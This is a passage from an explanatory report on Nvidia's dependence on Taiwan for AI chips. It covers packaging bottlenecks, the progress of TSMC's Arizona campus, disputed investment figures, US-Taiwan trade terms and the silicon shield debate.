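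Even that estimate is generous, because inventory includes raw materials and half-finished products, and memory stacks are useless without processors. If a third of the inventory were finished goods, they would last about six weeks at Nvidia's fiscal 2026 sales pace, or less if a conflict trapped the part held in Asia. But server makers and cloud companies hold some chips that they have bought but not yet switched on, so the industry would have a little more time than Nvidia's inventory alone would provide.

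### The scarcest step

A finished AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the wafers for Nvidia's chips and 5% of the packaging came from outside Taiwan, and that memory was plentiful. For every 100 chips Nvidia normally sells, factories elsewhere could make the processors for 20 but package only 5, and the other 15 processors would go into storage.

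| Illustrative case | Wafers made outside Taiwan | Packaging done outside Taiwan | Finished chips that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Twice the wafers | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Twice the packaging | 20% | 10% | 10% |

In this example, a new wafer plant in Arizona would not increase the supply of finished chips during the crisis, but a modest packaging plant would double it. Actual supply could be lower than the share available at the scarcest production stage, because the surviving packaging lines might not suit the surviving wafers.

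Nvidia does not publish the share of its packaging done outside Taiwan, but Trefis's account of CoWoS capacity suggests that it is small. Amkor in South Korea and Intel in New Mexico do other kinds of advanced packaging, but Nvidia would have to adapt its products to their methods. Samsung and Intel could also make advanced processors outside Taiwan, though redesigning a chip for a different foundry would probably take more than a year.

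The calculation covers only one point in time, so it understates the value of wafer plants in a long crisis. An advanced wafer plant takes longer to build than a packaging plant, so a country that already made the wafers could recover sooner. Arizona's wafers might yield few finished chips in the first months but be very valuable in the second year.

### Arizona in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, President Trump joined TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, in Phoenix to break ground on the fifth phase of the campus. Wei said that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. Later that day, TSMC said its official investment "remains US$265 billion" and that Wei had already mentioned the $100 billion in July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official stood by the $365 billion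 figure.

The smaller total, $265 billion, is almost certainly right. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), issued in July, adds that month's $100 billion pledge to the original $65 billion and another $100 billion from March 2025. The White House's $365 billion figure appears to count the July pledge twice. According to a Taiwanese news report, 黃俊凱's *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also used the $265 billion figure at the ceremony until Trump leaned over and said "365" in his ear.

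Much of the money is for plants that do not exist yet. TSMC says it currently plans six wafer plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, and intends to build several more plants after those. The nanometre figures in the table are names for generations of manufacturing process, and newer generations have smaller numbers.

| Plant | Process | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First wafer plant | 4-nanometre | Volume production since late 2024 |
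| Second wafer plant | 3-nanometre | Building complete; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third wafer plant | 2-nanometre or newer | Under construction |
| Fourth wafer plant | 2-nanometre or newer | Early construction began by April 2026 |
| Fifth wafer plant | 2-nanometre or newer | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction began by April 2026 |
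| Second packaging plant, sixth wafer plant and about four more | 2-nanometre or newer for the wafers | Planned |

The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* says the first plant's yields, the share of chips that come out usable, are comparable to those in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC moved up the second plant's start from 2028 because American customers pressed for it.

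Nvidia says it is producing Blackwell wafers in volume in Arizona, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Urged to Diversify Chip Production as Nvidia Reliance Raises Risks*. Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre process, which the one plant now running there can provide. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process that TSMC will not offer in volume in Arizona until the second half of 2027. As Nvidia's customers switch to the newer chips, the share of their demand met from Arizona could fall for a while, even if the plant runs at full capacity.

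Other companies' output in Phoenix is a poor guide to Nvidia's, though the numbers look more impressive. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, reports that Apple expects the number of its chips made there to pass 100 million by the end of the year, and that AMD has shipped millions of Arizona-made processors. But a phone chip is much smaller than an AI processor, so a wafer holds many more of them, and phone makers often use cheaper packaging than CoWoS.

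The main gap in Arizona is packaging. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported in April that TSMC had started early construction of its first packaging plant in Phoenix. Amkor is building another packaging plant nearby and said in 2025 that it expected to start production there in early 2028. Until one of these plants opens, Blackwell wafers made in Phoenix almost certainly have to be sent to Taiwan to be packaged into working AI chips.

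Once TSMC has built all the plants it has announced, about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. TSMC gave the same percentage in April 2025, when it planned six wafer plants there rather than the roughly ten it plans now. Either the city reused an old figure, or TSMC now expects to expand in Taiwan about as fast as in America. In either case, most of its newest capacity would remain outside the United States.

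### The sentence in the 10-K

Nvidia states in its 10-K, filed in February 2026, that third parties "outside of the United States" make and package its wafers. Taken literally, that statement was already out of date, because Nvidia and TSMC had celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix four months earlier.

The sentence is much more accurate about finished chips, because the Arizona wafers still needed packaging in Asia. An investor who trusted it would overestimate the foreign share of wafer production, and one who relied on news of the Phoenix plant could easily overlook packaging. Nvidia may also have considered its Arizona output too small to justify rewriting the sentence. Outsiders can't check this because Nvidia does not disclose what share of its wafers comes from Arizona.

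### Nvidia's pledge and Washington's terms

In April 2025, Nvidia said it planned to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. Spread evenly, the full $500 billion would be $125 billion a year, about a third of Nvidia's annual sales at their mid-2026 pace. TSMC would make the chips in Phoenix, and Amkor and the Taiwanese company SPIL would package and test chips in Arizona. Foxconn and Wistron would build servers in Houston and Dallas.

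However, the pledge is for finished infrastructure, so a server built in Texas could count towards it at full value even if its memory came from Korea and its processors were packaged in Taiwan. The $500 billion is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Nvidia could still deliver without Taiwan.

The American government has encouraged the move with subsidies and tariffs. 黃俊凱 notes that TSMC can receive up to $6.6 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. That is about a tenth of TSMC's original $65 billion plan, but 2.5% of the current one. The tax credit for chip plants, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25% to 35% of eligible investment, could be worth far more.

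The federal government has been less consistent about research. In August 2025, the Commerce Department cancelled a contract worth up to $7.4 billion for running the National Semiconductor Technology Center. EconoTimes reported that congressional auditors later found the restructuring had delayed the programme by at least two years.

The trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026 links investment to tariffs. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion directly, and the U.S. Department of Commerce describes another $250 billion as additional investment to bring other parts of the chip supply chain to America. The supplier parks planned in Texas would help bring those parts over, which matters because a wafer plant that depends on chemicals and parts from Taiwan would not run for long if shipments stopped.

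Under the terms announced in January, a Taiwanese company building chip plants in America can import up to 2.5 times the plants' planned capacity free of the special tariffs on semiconductors. Once the plants are finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. The terms give TSMC a reason to announce large American projects, but they still let it import more chips from Taiwan without paying those tariffs than its American plants can make.

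Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that Taiwanese companies are expanding in the United States by choice (Lee, 2026, *Jensen Huang says no need to 'point a gun' at Taiwan*). TSMC attributed the earlier opening of its second plant to customer demand, which supports his claim. But TSMC made its two $100 billion pledges while the US government was threatening or negotiating tariffs on chips, so demand is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Huang also has a business reason to avoid blaming either government.

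### Security or delay

Even with its own packaging, TSMC's finished Arizona campus would belong to a company whose headquarters and most experienced engineers are in Taiwan. It could probably keep making existing chips without them for some time, but it would struggle to develop new ones. Supporters say the plants make America's chip supply more secure, and the City of Phoenix predicts that the finished campus will be an "independent leading-edge semiconductor manufacturing cluster". That independence is doubtful if the campus needs engineers in Taiwan to develop new chips.

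The Atlantic Council commentary that EconoTimes reported on 2 December makes a more cautious case for building in America. JP Schnapper-Casteras, who wrote it, is a senior fellow at the council and general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Schnapper-Casteras wants more wafer and packaging capacity in both the United States and allied countries, but accepts that new factories and skilled workers will take years. Packaging matters because wafer plants alone would leave the scarcest step in Taiwan.

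The commentary also points out that Huang's 11-day absence from Nvidia in November shook stock markets, and argues that a six-month blockade could do much more damage. The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison does little to support it, because investors worried about Nvidia's leadership during the absence, while a blockade would stop deliveries no matter who was in charge.

Critics think the plants will come too late. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that shortages of labour and water could keep them from making a meaningful difference before the US-China AI race reaches a decisive stage. It also notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. That is very unlikely for advanced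 chips, because TSMC's construction schedule already ran past 2030 before the company added the latest plants.

Much of this disagreement is about when a crisis might happen. In 2027, Arizona could supply 4-nanometre wafers and perhaps the first 3-nanometre ones, with little or no CoWoS packaging. By the mid-2030s, it might make a substantial share of the world's most advanced AI chips from start to finish. The plants would therefore help little if a conflict came soon, but they could help a great deal if the danger lasts for decades.

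### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan, either by deterring China from attacking or by giving other countries a reason to defend the island. If that is true, moving production to Arizona could make Nvidia's supply safer in a war while making war more likely. *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government accepts the American expansion but also supports more TSMC plants at home. Growth at home would preserve the shield along with much of the dependence that Nvidia warns about.

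In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Lyle Goldstein (2026) argues that TSMC's investment could increase America's economic interest in protecting Taiwan and help draw the United States into a war with China. Goldstein says the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" to strengthen Taiwan's silicon shield. Goldstein also argues that protecting chip plants in Taiwan cannot justify American military intervention.

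An American government that had spent years promoting the Phoenix campus might be more willing to defend Taiwan if losing the island would leave the campus idle. This argument weakens as the campus becomes more self-sufficient, because the United States would then lose less by staying out of a war. Goldstein accepts that, in theory, plants in the United States should make the country less dependent on foreign supply in a crisis.

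The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that Washington use the dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability in the Taiwan Strait, both at home and with Beijing, instead of waiting for new factories to remove the dependence. This would not give Nvidia a second source of chips, but it could reduce the chance of needing one.

The case should be easier to make in Washington than in Beijing. The same article says that China wants unification regardless of economic benefit, and that Chinese regulators are considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. If China learns to do without Taiwanese chips, the threat of losing them will deter it less. Beijing would still have to consider the other consequences of a war, such as lost trade and sanctions, but those do not depend on where TSMC makes Nvidia's processors.
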